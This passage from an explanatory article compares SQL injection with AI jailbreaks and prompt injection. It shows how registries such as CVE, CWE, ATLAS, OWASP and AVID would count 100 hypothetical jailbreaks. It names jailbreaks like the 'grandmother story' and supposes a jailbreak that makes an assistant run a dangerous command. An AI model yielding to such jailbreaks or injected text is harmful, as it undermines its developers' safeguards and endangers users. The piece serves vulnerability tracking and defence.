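CWE-89, SQL injection, is as broad as a jailbreak class would be. It covers every attack string and every program that uses an SQL database, and it too will always count as one kind of weakness. It is still useful despite this. SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's 2025 Top 25, up one place from the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

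The ranking is possible because each SQL injection flaw is at a particular place in a particular program. The maker of Booking can search the code for every line that builds a database command. If three of 40 such lines paste in a visitor's text, the company has three places to repair. After repairing them, it can say with some confidence that none of the 40 is vulnerable, even to attack strings nobody has invented yet.

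A chatbot's developer has no such list of places to check. Even if the developer tests 10,000 prompts and none of them jailbreaks the model, that is little evidence about a new kind of prompt. MITRE recommends running each test several times, because a model's answers vary, and repeating the tests whenever the model's weights change. Unlike a repaired line in Booking, which stays repaired until a programmer edits it, an old jailbreak may return when the model is retrained for some other purpose.

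Some attacks on AI products closely resemble SQL injection. MITRE compares many prompt injections to "second-order" SQL injection, in which one program stores hostile text safely and another later pastes it into a command. For example, a guest might register under a surname that contains a stray quotation mark, which does no harm until a monthly report program pastes the name into a database command. In an AI product, the model may output hostile text to a program that trusts it. Programmers can find and fix the flaw in that program, so a CNA can count it.

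With the grandmother story, the harm is the answer itself. A person reads the recipe, so there may be no other program to check for a flaw. If the same jailbreak made an assistant run a dangerous command, the company could at least count the missing restriction on commands as one flaw.

### One jailbreak in five registries

Suppose the grandmother story works on the four chatbots from the previous section, two of which run the same model. Testers then find 99 more jailbreaks that also work on all four, each using a different tactic. The table shows how each registry would probably file them.

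| Registry | Unit | Where the story would go | Count for the story | Count for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vulnerability in a product | Probably nowhere; if jailbreaks were eligible, one ID per model | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |
| CWE | Weakness | CWE-1039, after careful review | 1 | 1 |
| ATLAS | Attack technique | LLM Jailbreak, perhaps with direct prompt injection | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Risk category | Prompt Injection, the closest heading | 1 | 1 |
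| AVID | Report | One report for all the models, or one for each | 1 or 3 | 100 or 300 |

The CVE figure of three assumes that the CNA can't tell whether the jailbreaks are independently fixable and treats shared weights like shared code. The CWE figure assumes that an analyst labels the jailbreaks at all, which normally happens only if they have a vulnerability record. The entries in CWE, ATLAS and the OWASP list already exist, so filing the story there would not add new ones.

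Only AVID's total grows with the number of jailbreaks. For example, AVID has a single report, AVID-2026-R0059, on the "Urgent Health Inquiry" jailbreak, and it covers multiple models. The total also depends on what people choose to submit. If the testers kept 90 of their jailbreaks private, AVID would have ten or 30 reports, even though the chatbots would be no safer.

If the developers retrained their models and 99 of the 100 jailbreaks stopped working, that would be a large improvement, but none of the totals in the table would fall. AVID would still have its old reports, any CVE IDs would remain on the list, and the one jailbreak that still worked would belong to the same weakness, technique and risk category as before.
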